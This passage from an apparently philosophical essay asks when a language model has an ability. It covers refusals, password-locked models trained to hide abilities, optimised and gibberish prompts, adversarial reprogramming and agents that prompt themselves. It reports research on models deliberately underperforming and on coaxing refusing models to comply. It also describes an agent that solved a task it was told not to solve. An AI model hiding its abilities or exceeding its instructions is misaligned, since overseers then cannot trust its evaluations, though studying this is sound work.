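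This resembles Albritton's distinction between the will and the way. It also fits developers' worry that someone will find a way to make a refusing model comply. But it is hard to see how to measure such a capability. Voudouris and colleagues propose recording how the probability of success changes as the task gets harder. For a model that always refuses, that probability is zero at every difficulty, so its results look the same as those of a model that knows nothing.

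Their solution is to test the model on harmless tasks that have the same structure as the dangerous one and then extrapolate, as engineers estimate a material's breaking load without breaking it. They say the main challenge is finding a measure of difficulty that applies to both kinds of task. The challenge is serious because a model could be good at ordinary chemistry and still lack one fact that the dangerous task requires.

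### Abilities that researchers have hidden

It would help to study models whose abilities we know in advance. *Password-locked models*, a post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described how to make some by training a model to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. One purpose was to find out how well tests of ability work on models that "aren't trying".

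Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) carried out the main experiments in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each model on a strong model's answers to prompts containing a password and a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. For programming problems, they trained a model with about seven billion weights to answer like one with about a billion unless it saw the password. Anyone who knows the password can check that the ability is there. Lehrer could only stipulate that his man would take a candy if he tried, whereas the researchers made the corresponding claim about their models true.

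They then tried to bring out the abilities by fine-tuning, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Examples from one subject often unlocked abilities in others, and sometimes abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password. One worked solution is too little to teach a model to program, so the example must mainly have got the model to use what it had already learned. This supports Harding and Sharadin's view that training can change what a model tries to do and leave its abilities intact.

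When there were no good examples, Greenblatt and colleagues marked the model's own answers right or wrong and trained it towards the right ones. This often worked too, but not when the locked model gave almost no right answers to reward. On mathematics, for instance, a model that imitated a very weak one rarely produced a correct solution.

These models were small by today's standards, and the researchers point out that an artificial lock may differ from whatever keeps abilities hidden naturally. The model may have learned only the rule "imitate the weak model unless you see the password", while a naturally hidden ability may depend on the context in much more complicated ways. The training may also have made the strong answers unusually easy to bring back. In a side experiment, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked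 later by fine-tuning.

It isn't obvious that a locked model is failing to try. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the weak model to make real but poor attempts, because otherwise it often made no meaningful attempt at the task. Without the password, a locked model therefore gives wrong answers that depend on the question, and by Harding and Sharadin's test it may well be trying and failing. Alternatively, it may be trying to answer like a weaker model. A chess player who loses on purpose also chooses moves that depend on the position, and we would need to look for a pattern in her mistakes to know that she wasn't trying to win. Either way, Harding and Sharadin's analysis implies that the model has the ability, because it tries and succeeds under some background conditions, namely those that include the password.

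Greenblatt and colleagues reach the same verdict with a looser definition. They say that a model has an ability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the ability itself. The ability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know which prompt would do this, so it can be hidden from a tester but not from the person who chose the password. They also note that showing a model lacks an ability is difficult, since there may always be a prompt that nobody has found.

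*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments on abilities that the researchers knew to be present. How much these abilities showed depended heavily on the prompt, and one model withheld them under every prompt the researchers tried. As far as those prompts go, that model was a perfect refuser. But it would be strange to say that its training had removed the ability, as Harding and Sharadin are inclined to say of a perfect refuser, when the researchers had good evidence that it was still there. "Hidden" seems a better word. Harding and Sharadin's intuition may depend on imagining that we can find out about the ability only by prompting.

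### An ability that nobody asked for

Not every gap between what a model can do and what it does is like an aversion. *Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) examined whether language models, in stories and in practical advice, resolve problems with solutions that have no proper cause, such as divine intervention or an unexplained coincidence. GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each wrote a story and gave advice about each of ten situations, such as a shortage of resources or a conflict between people, and did both five times. By Shigemura's count, none of the 300 outputs contained a solution of this kind.

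Shigemura then ran 90 separate trials asking the models for examples of such solutions. GPT-5.2 Instant provided them in 25 of its 30 trials, Claude Opus 4.5 in 26 and Gemini 3 Pro in 24. He concludes that the models have the ability and that something selects against using it when they write.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In the 90 trials, the models listed examples of divine intervention, which doesn't directly show that they would succeed at ending a story with one if they tried. It would be surprising if they couldn't, but this would have been easy to test. Shigemura also did all the classifying himself, and he counted a solution as having a cause within the story whenever it could be read that way. He calculates that the true rate is probably below 1.2%, but the 300 outputs came from only 20 different prompts, so we can infer little from this figure about stories in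 general.

Even if we accept the result, it doesn't suggest that the models were unable to try. Nobody asked them for a miracle, and a writer who leaves miracles out of a story about a missed deadline isn't necessarily averse to them. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, miracles had low availability under those 20 prompts. Low availability can mean that a model declines a task when asked, or that the task didn't come up, and only the former resembles Lehrer's case.

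### How a refusing model differs from a man with a phobia

Comparing a refusing model to a man with a phobia assumes that a model can have abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word for agents, so a glass has a disposition to break but no abilities. If a model is more like the glass, it has a disposition to output refusals, and "it can't bring itself to answer" is only a figure of speech. Harding and Sharadin avoid taking sides, and their analysis works either way. But Lehrer's example is convincing partly because we can imagine the man wanting a candy and being stopped by his fear, and their test for trying doesn't require any such conflict.

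The refusal also differs from the man's phobia in that developers train it into the model on purpose, to stop the model from trying. This makes the model more like Jaster's brainwashed cult follower. The training may also explain why testers are reluctant to accept a refusal as final, since they know that the model could write about the forbidden subject before it was trained not to, or that a similar model still can.

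A million dollars might reveal that the man could take a candy all along, or it might make him able to. Another difference is that these two possibilities are very hard to separate for a model, because a reason to comply is just more text in the prompt. Adding "this is for a safety exercise" to the prompt might work as a reason does, or it might work more like the chance brain event that frees the man from his aversion. Harding and Sharadin's test wouldn't distinguish these cases, since the model ends up trying in both.

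A model's chance of trying is easier to measure than the man's, because a tester can restart the model many times from the same weights and the same prompt and count the attempts. If the model tries in three of ten thousand runs, its chance of trying under that prompt is about 0.03%. Nobody can offer the man the same bowl ten thousand times and wipe his memory after each offer, so we have to guess how likely he is to reach for it.

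## Abilities that appear only under unnatural or optimised prompts

Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models that wrote good programs only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers had installed the lock themselves, so they knew what the password brought out. It is harder to interpret a model that fails under every natural prompt but succeeds after a line of gibberish found by a computer search. The gibberish might work like a password and bring out an ability the model already had, or it might contain the answers in a form that the model can use but a person can't recognise.

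### Three views of strange prompts

On the most permissive view, any prompt counts. A prompt doesn't change the weights or calculate anything, so whatever the model does in response is the work of the weights, even if it proves a theorem after a line of gibberish. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, defend something close to this. They consider the complaint that testers can raise a score just by trying more prompts, much as a researcher can get a significant result by running enough analyses. They reply that a language model by itself is only a probability distribution, which gives no answers until someone adds a prompt and a way of sampling, so there is no performance of the model alone for the prompt to distort. A better score from a better prompt shows what the system running on that prompt can do, just as we measure a program's speed on a particular computer.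 They conclude that testers optimise their prompts too little.

This credits the ability to the model and the prompt together. We can accept that and still want to know what the model contributed, because people will use the same model with other prompts.

A stricter view is that only prompts that ask for the task count. Harding and Sharadin come close to this view by counting only successes in which the model was trying to do the task. They want to exclude what they call gerrymandered background conditions, such as a prompt that lets the model succeed by repeating information the user put in it. The best argument for this view is that having an ability means being able to do something when one sets out to do it, so someone who gets the right answer while doing something else hasn't shown the ability.

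It is hard to define what counts as asking a model to do something. A rule that a person must be able to read the prompt as a request excludes garbled prompts that the model responds to just as it does to a question. A rule that requires only that the model's outputs change when the task changes, and stay the same otherwise, includes things nobody would call a request, such as a border of coloured noise around a picture.

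A third view is that whether a model has an ability depends on how much of the solution the prompt supplies. An actor who needs only the first word of a speech knows the speech, but one who needs every word whispered to him doesn't, even though he says all the right words. Jo's instruction to set out the situation before answering was like the first word, since it would suit almost any question. A list of answers would be like the whispering. This view explains why the other two are attractive, because an ordinary request supplies very little of the solution, so when it works, most of the solution must have come from the weights. But the view is useful only if we can estimate how much of the solution a prompt supplies.

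### When there is always some prompt

The permissive view becomes too generous if a suitable prompt exists for almost any task. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a single transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and prove that it can compute anything a computer program can, given the right prompt.

In their proof, Qiu and colleagues define a simple kind of program that works on two tapes of 0s and 1s. Each instruction moves along a tape, writes a symbol, jumps to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or stops. They write the program out as a prompt and build a transformer that carries out the instructions one at a time. The transformer adds a record of each step to its output, so it can work out what is on the tapes from the text so far. It can't have memorised every task, because there are infinitely many tasks and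 its size is finite. The prompt can't just list the answers either, because a task can have infinitely many inputs.

If any prompt counts, this transformer can play perfect chess and translate Finnish as well as any program could. But by the same reasoning, a new laptop can do your taxes because somebody could write software for it. Without help, the transformer can only follow instructions. The case is artificial, since Qiu and colleagues designed the weights for this purpose and assumed exact arithmetic. A model that learned from ordinary text might follow such a prompt badly or not at all. Even so, a theory of ability should give the right answer about this case.

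Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that a GPT-style transformer, which is closer to the networks people use, can produce any output if given the right input. Roughly, each layer calculates a correction and adds it to the layer's input. The layer first rescales its input to a standard size, so the correction stays within a fixed limit however large the input is. Getting a particular output requires an input that equals this output minus the correction calculated from that input, and a theorem from topology guarantees that there is one.

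This holds for almost every setting of the weights, regardless of training, so a network with random weights would almost certainly have the same property. That some input makes a network output a correct recipe is therefore no evidence that the network has learned any chemistry. Jiang and Haghtalab recommend caution about judging a model's safety from its outputs when people can choose inputs far outside normal use. They also stress that their proof doesn't show that anyone could find the input in a reasonable time. Their inputs are lists of numbers that can vary continuously, whereas a text prompt can only combine items from a fixed vocabulary.

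Prompts made of text have stricter limits. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that for any transformer there are long answers that no much shorter prompt will reliably bring out, because there are fewer short prompts than long answers. They also show that when a prompt is very much longer than the answer, the question hardly matters, since the transformer gives nearly the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token (a word or piece of a word).

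### How much twenty tokens can carry

We can measure a prompt's capacity in bits, where one bit can answer one yes-or-no question. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂(50,000), or about 15.6 bits, so twenty tokens carry about 312 bits. The answer to a question with four options takes two bits, so twenty tokens could encode the answers to 156 such questions.

Counting gives the same result. There are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different twenty-token prompts and about 8.3 × 10⁹³ possible answer keys for 156 questions, so there are enough prompts for each answer key to have its own. If a search keeps whichever prompt does best on 150 questions, and that prompt gets a perfect score, the model could in principle still know none of the answers.

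This is an upper limit, because the model would have to read the prompt as a perfectly efficient code, and nobody trained it to do that. But a search over prompts can mislead us even when no prompt encodes the answers. Suppose a model guesses the answers to twenty questions with four options each, and guesses afresh under every new prompt. Its chance of getting twelve or more right under a given prompt is about 0.09%. If the search tries 1,000 prompts, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them produces a score that high. We might then report that the model scores 60% with the right prompt, when it is only guessing and would average 25%.

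A short prompt can account for less of a model's score when there are many more questions. If the answers to 2,000 questions follow no pattern, a perfect code of 312 bits could raise a guessing model's accuracy from 25% to about 47%. So if a twenty-token prompt gets a model to 95% on 2,000 questions, most of the success must come from the model, even if the search for the prompt used those same questions.

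Yu and colleagues calculate how many questions a search needs for its score to be trustworthy. By their formula, it takes about 183,000 questions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no prompt of up to twenty tokens scores more than ten percentage points above or below its true score on questions of that kind. To show how misleading a smaller sample can be, they construct a transformer and a set of questions for which some prompt works on nearly all the questions in the sample and almost none of the others. By their formula, 47 tokens are enough to do this for a sample of 100.

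If we settle on the prompt first and then test it on questions that the search never used, a standard statistical inequality gives the same guarantee with far fewer questions, only 185. This rules out a prompt that contains the answers, but not one that contains a useful pattern, which would also work on new questions. To detect such a pattern, we can repeat the search on a network with the same design but random weights. If the search still succeeds, the prompt is supplying some of the ability that we might otherwise have credited to the model.

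### Image classifiers that learned to count squares

Researchers had used both controls on image classifiers before prompts for language models became a subject of study. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, took six networks that could sort photographs into 1,000 categories and left their weights unchanged. They placed small pictures from a different task in the middle of a larger image and used a search to choose the colours of the border, which was the same for every picture. They gave the categories new meanings, so that "white shark" stood for three squares and "ostrich" for ten.

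With the right border, the networks counted the squares in a picture correctly between 97.6% and 99.99% of the time. With another border, they correctly read 95% to 98% of handwritten digits that the search for the border hadn't used. They also sorted unseen small colour photographs into ten new categories with 59% to 69% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

Elsayed and colleagues point out that if a network's output were just a weighted sum of its input, a border could only push it towards one answer or another, without changing what the network does with the picture in the middle. So the border must have affected how the network processed the picture.

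When the digit task was repeated on six networks with random weights, four got between 10% and 19%, which is close to guessing, and another got 45%. But one got 93%, almost as good as its trained version. If any prompt counts, we would have to say that a network which has never learned anything can read handwriting. It seems better to say that the border supplied the method. The border had about 266,000 adjustable numbers, and a basic program for reading digits needs fewer than 8,000.

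The other results suggest that training usually matters, but they don't show why. Elsayed and colleagues couldn't determine whether no suitable border existed for the random networks or the search had failed to find one. They mention that random weights might be badly scaled. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) quotes the conclusion of *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021) that the technique "usually fails when applied to untrained networks", but adds that when and why it works is still largely a mystery.

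Elsayed and colleagues tested whether the networks relied on digits resembling things in photographs. They scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way, which removed any resemblance, and the trained networks still classified about 97% correctly. Training had apparently given the networks a large supply of pattern detectors, which the border could put to a new use. Calling this an ability to read scrambled digits seems misleading, even though much of the performance came from the weights.

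### Facts that a search can find in an empty network

Researchers tested what BERT, an early language model, knew by asking it to fill blanks in sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". With prompts written by people, it answered 31.1% correctly on a set of about 34,000 facts. They took this as a lower bound on its knowledge, because BERT might know facts that the wording failed to bring out, and began to search for better prompts. AutoPrompt, a method that produces odd strings of words, raised the score to 42.2%. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, raised it to 48.6% with OptiPrompt, which directly adjusts the numbers that represent words in the network and so isn't limited to real words.

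Zhong and colleagues found a weakness in the evidence that BERT knew more facts than people had thought. The searches used different facts from the test, and learning where Dante was born doesn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born. But facts of the same kind often follow patterns. A simple statistical program got 24.6% of the test right after seeing only the facts that the searches used. It had learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

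They then ran the searches on a copy of BERT with random weights. OptiPrompt still got some facts right, mostly by making the network give the most common answer every time. AutoPrompt got none, presumably because searching is harder on a random network. With the trained BERT, though, AutoPrompt had found prompts for six kinds of fact that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of them made BERT answer "bishop" to every question about what position someone had held. So a search's failure on an untrained network doesn't prove that its prompts contribute nothing to a trained one.

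Zhong and colleagues therefore split the test facts into about 10,500 "easy" ones, which the statistical program or a retrained BERT could predict from the search data, and about 23,500 "hard" ones, which neither could. The table shows how often BERT was right with each kind of prompt.

| Prompts | All facts | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
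| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beat the human prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones. Most of its advantage may have come from patterns in the search data, not from BERT. OptiPrompt's advantage of 8.7 points on the hard facts is better evidence that BERT had stored some facts that ordinary wording missed. That evidence isn't conclusive, because Zhong and colleagues say the hard facts might follow patterns that their checks didn't catch.

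### Facts that depend on the wording

Another control is to reword the prompt. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) uses many prompts for each fact and scores models on consistency as well as accuracy. It concludes that models hold more knowledge than even the best single wording brings out. This supports the people who searched for better prompts, at least in their claim that BERT held more knowledge than it showed.

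A model may produce a fact under one wording and not under others. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses two words to avoid a dispute over whether such a model knows the fact. A model has *encoded* a fact if some context that leads up to the fact brings it out. It *knows* the fact only if it can recall it however someone phrases the question, including when they ask in the opposite direction. To test for encoding, the researchers give the model a source text that stops just before the fact and see whether it completes the sentence.

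Rewording a prompt shows how widely the model can use what it has, whereas new questions and untrained networks help show whether the answer came from the model or from the prompt. Suppose a model produces a rare fact after exactly one strange string, and we have ruled out that the string contains the fact. Then the fact must be somewhere in the weights, and the failure of every other string shows only that it is hard to get out. Conversely, a prompt that contains the answers might still work after a good deal of rewording, because the new version can contain them too.

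### Unreadable prompts that work like readable ones

Optimised prompts often look like nonsense, but some work in ways we can understand. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes garbled prompts that each affect a model much as a particular readable prompt does. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, give the example "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect". Several models are more likely to explain how stars form after this string than after the question "What leads to the creation of new stars?"

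Rakotonirina and colleagues examined such strings in six models. Each string was ten tokens long and made the model continue with a particular sentence. The last token mattered most and usually led naturally into the sentence. About a fifth of the tokens had no effect on the output. Others were filler that many unrelated tokens could replace. The rest were keywords that only a few related words could replace, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". When the researchers looked at a string and its result and marked the tokens that seemed important, they were mostly right. A typical marked token had 2 substitutes that would leave the result unchanged, and a typical unmarked token had 15.

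The strings were therefore less alien than they looked, and some of the same effects appeared with ordinary text. But we can't infer much from the strings about what the models know, because they were long enough to specify the sentences completely. Ten tokens carry about 156 bits, and the sentences averaged about eight tokens, which would take about 131 bits to specify even if they were random. Specifying them would take far less than that, because they were fluent English that the model had already produced after a readable prompt.

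Garbled prompts are also fragile. *Prompts have evil twins* reports that randomly replacing some of their tokens damages them more than it damages readable prompts. Shuffling their tokens damages them more in some model families than in others.

A later experiment has better controls. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for unreadable versions of short passages. They used two small models to check that the results could be translated back into English. They then gave the unreadable passages to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked questions about them in plain English. Some of the passages were about things that don't exist, so no model could answer from memory. The others were 100 easy mathematics problems.

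To find out how much the models could do just by spotting familiar words, Duan and colleagues also shuffled the words of the original passages and mixed in some special characters. The five models had these average scores:

| Passages | Readable | Shuffled | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Mathematics problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The words alone, without their order, explain much of the result, since the models answered over half of the questions about invented facts from a shuffled passage. But the search added about 26 points on both sets, even though the models tested had played no part in it and the task was different from the translation it had used. Luck or a secret code that works on only one network can't easily explain this gain.

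All three views of strange prompts agree about these results. The weights did the computation, the questions stated the task, and the passage for a mathematics problem contains the numbers but not the solution. But the results do show that models can read text that people can't. The same models do better with readable passages, so the unreadable ones didn't reveal any skill that was missing before. It would be more surprising if an unreadable prompt made a model solve a kind of problem that it fails in plain English, and kept working on new problems after the search was over. We would then have good reason to think the ability was in the weights, provided the prompt was too short to contain the method.

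### Hypnosis and odd cues

People can also have abilities that depend on strange conditions. Harding and Sharadin mention someone who might be able to distinguish Ming vases from forgeries only while humming show tunes. The tunes contain no information about vases, so it would be silly to say that she can't do it.

Suppose instead that a woman can recite a poem from her childhood only under hypnosis. If the hypnotist has never read the poem, the words must have come from her. If he knows it well and asks her about it line by line, he might unknowingly give her the words in his questions. We could check by using a hypnotist who doesn't know the poem, or by asking the same questions of a woman who never learned it. Testers of AI models use new questions and untrained networks for the same reason.

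If someone hypnotised Lehrer's man and he calmly took a red candy, this wouldn't show that he was able to take one before, because the hypnosis would have suspended his aversion. Similarly, if a strange prompt gets a refusing model to do a task, that doesn't show the model would try when asked in ordinary words.

The comparison isn't exact, because hypnosis changes the man's state of mind, whereas a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. If we identify the model with its weights, as Harding and Sharadin do, the model that succeeds after the gibberish is the same one that failed before, so it is more natural to say that the model had the ability all along than to say this of the man. But it matters who can provide the special condition. The woman with the vases can start humming whenever she likes, but the woman with the poem has to wait for a hypnotist. A model that succeeds only after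 a line of gibberish also depends on someone else, unless it can write the gibberish itself.

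## Models that supply their own eliciting prompts

A language model continues from its own words as well as the user's, so the text it writes can act as a prompt. In self-elicitation, a model brings out its own ability by writing reasoning, notes or scaffolding.

Whether a model can write its own hints matters for Lehrer's and Chisholm's objections. Suppose a model fails when we ask it plainly but succeeds after we add a hint. This shows that we can put the model into a state in which it succeeds, as a hypnotist might do with Lehrer's man, but not that the model can reach that state without us. If the model writes the hint itself in response to the plain request and then succeeds, it has reached that state without our hint. But researchers often supply something as well, such as a reminder, a score or a worked example, so we still have to ask how much the model contributed.

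### Reasoning before answering

The most common kind of self-elicitation is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, tested models on science problems where some condition makes the usual formula invalid. For example, we can treat the extra heat trapped by carbon dioxide as proportional to the increase in its concentration if that increase is small. For a doubling, this approximation gives 5.35 watts per square metre, but the right value is 3.71.

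With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 got 78.3% of 46 problems of this kind right and GPT-5.4 got 71.0%. With reasoning on, every frontier model in the comparison got between 97% and 99%. The problems were the same and nobody gave the models hints or marked their drafts, so the improvement came from text that the models wrote themselves.

Reasoning doesn't help if the model can't produce what is missing. Ran and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning among the smaller open models they tested on a wider set of problems. On 17 kinds of problem, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 23% right unaided, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas and 97% with just the formula it needed. Asking models to recall relevant formulas first helped much less. In a separate test, it raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and by only 1.4 for Qwen3-8B, a gain that could easily be chance.

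Noticing that the usual formula didn't apply wasn't enough either. When Ran and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash whether the formula applied, it said no for 32% of the problems where the formula failed and for 6% of those where it worked. Yet about half of its wrong answers matched what the usual formula gives, whether it had accepted the formula (52%) or rejected it (53%). Ran and colleagues point out that this doesn't tell us whether the right formula is missing from the model or just hard for it to reach.

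### What "Alright" does

Developers train models to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of text that earned a reward. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small base model, which had not had this training, with a version that had. On 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

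The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem". When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with "Alright" and then continue on its own, it got 13.2% right, a gain about a third as large as the one from training. The word contains no mathematics, so presumably it helps by making the model more likely to continue with text in which someone works through a problem.

Somebody else supplies the eliciting prompt "Alright" to the base model. The trained model writes "Alright" when given only the problem, so only the trained model elicits its own ability.

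Zhang and colleagues also let the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the improvement. Most of the changes they examined were ordinary differences in wording. The trained model wrote "Wait" about six times per answer, but a rule that inserted it at fixed kinds of places cut the base model's accuracy to 4.5%, so the timing of the changes seems to matter.

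The successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined contained about 240 changes each, and 240 well-chosen tokens can carry a lot of information about how to solve a problem. The 96% figure therefore doesn't mean that the base model was 96% of the way to a solution.

### Reasoning that was already among the possible answers

Before developers commonly trained models to reason in this way, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found reasoning in models trained only to predict text. They asked PaLM-2 Large whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. Its most likely answer was an odd year, which is wrong. But some less likely answers began with the year, such as "1964, an even year".

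Their method took the ten most likely first tokens and continued each with the most likely next token at every step. It then chose the answer in which the model was most confident, measured by how far the probability of each token in the final answer exceeded that of the next most likely token. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%. Sampling ten answers in the normal way and taking the most common one raised it only to 40.6%, because the model nearly always began by answering directly.

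The prompt contained only the question, and nobody told the software which answers were right. The model supplied the reasoning and the confidence, but Wang and Zhou's software forced it to consider ways of beginning an answer that it would rarely have chosen. Wang and Zhou also found that useful reasoning was rarer on complex artificial tasks, where worked examples in the prompt seemed to teach the model a method.

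### Prompts that a model writes for a copy of itself

A model can also write its instructions in advance. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied "skills", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples, that an agent (here, a model that runs in a loop and uses tools) can open while it works. In one condition, an agent read a task and wrote skills for it without solving it. A fresh copy of the agent then attempted the task with those skills. Nobody scored the skills or gave the first agent a chance to improve them.

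Li and colleagues compared these agents with agents given no skills and agents given skills prepared by people. The table shows the percentage of 87 tasks that each kind of agent completed, averaged over repeated attempts.

| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | People's skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
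| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with their own skills than with none, and Li and colleagues examined some of the attempts to find out why. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini attempts, the second copy never opened or mentioned the skills. In one Claude attempt, the first copy solved the task while preparing to write about it, saved the result in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task, and used up the attempt. In another task, the skill wrongly stated that some measurements were in millimetres, and the second copy relied on it and got an answer wrong by a factor of a thousand. The clearest success was a skill that listed the exact faults to fix in that one task, so it was more like an answer key than a method.

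Failing to open a useful skill is a separate problem from failing to write one. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine Before Acting*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the right skills for its tasks and found that it used them more often when it had spelled out what ability the next step needed. In their method, a model first imagines a skill that would help, then searches for real ones like it. With one search program, this raised the share of the needed skills in the top five results from 52.7% to 60.4%.

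Even when agents open their own skills, the skills may not help. *FinSkillBench* (2026) tests agents on investment tasks. Excluding one model, agents loaded the skills they had written in 97.7% of attempts, but the skills rarely made them more accurate. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports similar results for financial work. Skills prepared by people raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528, while skills the models wrote themselves raised it only to 0.371. The skills prepared by people helped most when they included tested programs for the calculations.

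*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), by contrast, reports that an agent's accuracy was 74.9% without skills, 81.2% with skills written by people, and 85.2% with skills it wrote itself. The agent's skills were much longer than people's, and the extra material included the file formats that the checking program expected. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning how the answers would be checked.

### Revising a prompt with and without a score

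A model that revises its own prompts usually needs a way to tell whether a new version is better. If an outside score decides which version to keep, the score is part of what produces the ability. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called SIGA, which has a model revise instructions, notes and skills using the rewards from earlier attempts, and keeps the versions that do best on separate test tasks. Although the model writes all the text, the choice between versions depends on someone who knows what counts as success.

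Using a score to choose one of 16 versions provides up to four bits of information about what works, so 50 such choices can provide up to 200 bits. Even this limited amount is enough to lead a model to wording that it would hardly ever have produced in response to a plain request. Error messages and corrected answers can provide far more.

We can find out what the model could have done alone by having it write versions of its own prompt and choose between them without seeing any scores. The agents in *SkillsBench* had no scores, but they also couldn't test and rewrite their skills, so their failure doesn't show that models can't revise prompts usefully by their own judgement.

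### Tools made during the work

An agent that makes its tools while it works has at least some evidence about what it needs. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) told an agent that could only type commands into a computer that it could write its own tools. After every step, they used a fixed message to prompt it to consider whether a new tool would help. The agent wrote programs for searching and editing code, and in one case a program to display an unusual file format used by libraries. It could see the output of its commands, but it had no scores from earlier attempts to learn from.

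To separate the effects, Xia and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 50 programming problems under three conditions. It solved 62% without making tools, 64% with an invitation to make them in the opening instructions, and 76% with a reminder in the message after each step as well. It therefore solved one more problem with the invitation alone, and another six with the reminder added.

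The reminder was the same for every problem and contained nothing about how to solve them, so the agent designed the tools itself. But it got the full benefit only after someone else prompted it to reflect. The gain was also smaller on the full set of 500 problems, where the same model went from 70.6% to 75.4%.

The method made a weaker model, GPT-5-Nano, perform worse. It solved 44% of the 50 problems in the basic version and 14% when it could make tools, because it misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. A model can therefore lack the ability to help itself, as it can lack any other ability, even if it does fairly well without such help.

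### Knowing when to try harder

A model can elicit its own abilities more efficiently if it can tell when a quick answer will fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models can predict their own success. They asked each model how likely it was to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had it attempt them. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

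In their next experiment, a model received nine offers of work in turn. It gained a dollar for each task it accepted and completed, and lost a dollar for each it accepted and failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. The models' decisions were broadly sensible given how likely they thought they were to succeed, so the problem was that they overestimated their chances.

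In the third experiment, ten models repeatedly estimated their chances of success while they worked on longer programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The models that reasoned before answering were no better at estimating their chances than the others.

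Later results are similar. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that before starting command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. Models are also too confident about finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents using Gemini 3 Pro gave the model's completed solutions a 77% chance of being right, but only 22% were right.

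Lehrer's man would succeed if he tried but can't try, whereas an overconfident model tries readily but stops short of the further steps it needs. It is more like the golfer Jones, who could have made his shot by aiming further to the right but didn't know about the wind. A model that is very confident in its first answer has no reason to check the formula, write a tool or look for a skill, even if it could.

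### Whether the regress returns

Suppose we say that a model can do a task if it can write the text that would bring the ability out. Chisholm would ask whether it can write that text, and if this takes another eliciting text, whether it can write that one. Live-SWE-agent seems to raise the same question. Its tools helped it solve problems, and a reminder helped it make the tools, so we can ask whether it could have reminded itself.

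The series is troublesome if each step needs a new "can". With a model, we can replace all the steps with one probability:

P(success | request) = the sum of P(z | request) × P(success | request, z) over every text z that the model might write first

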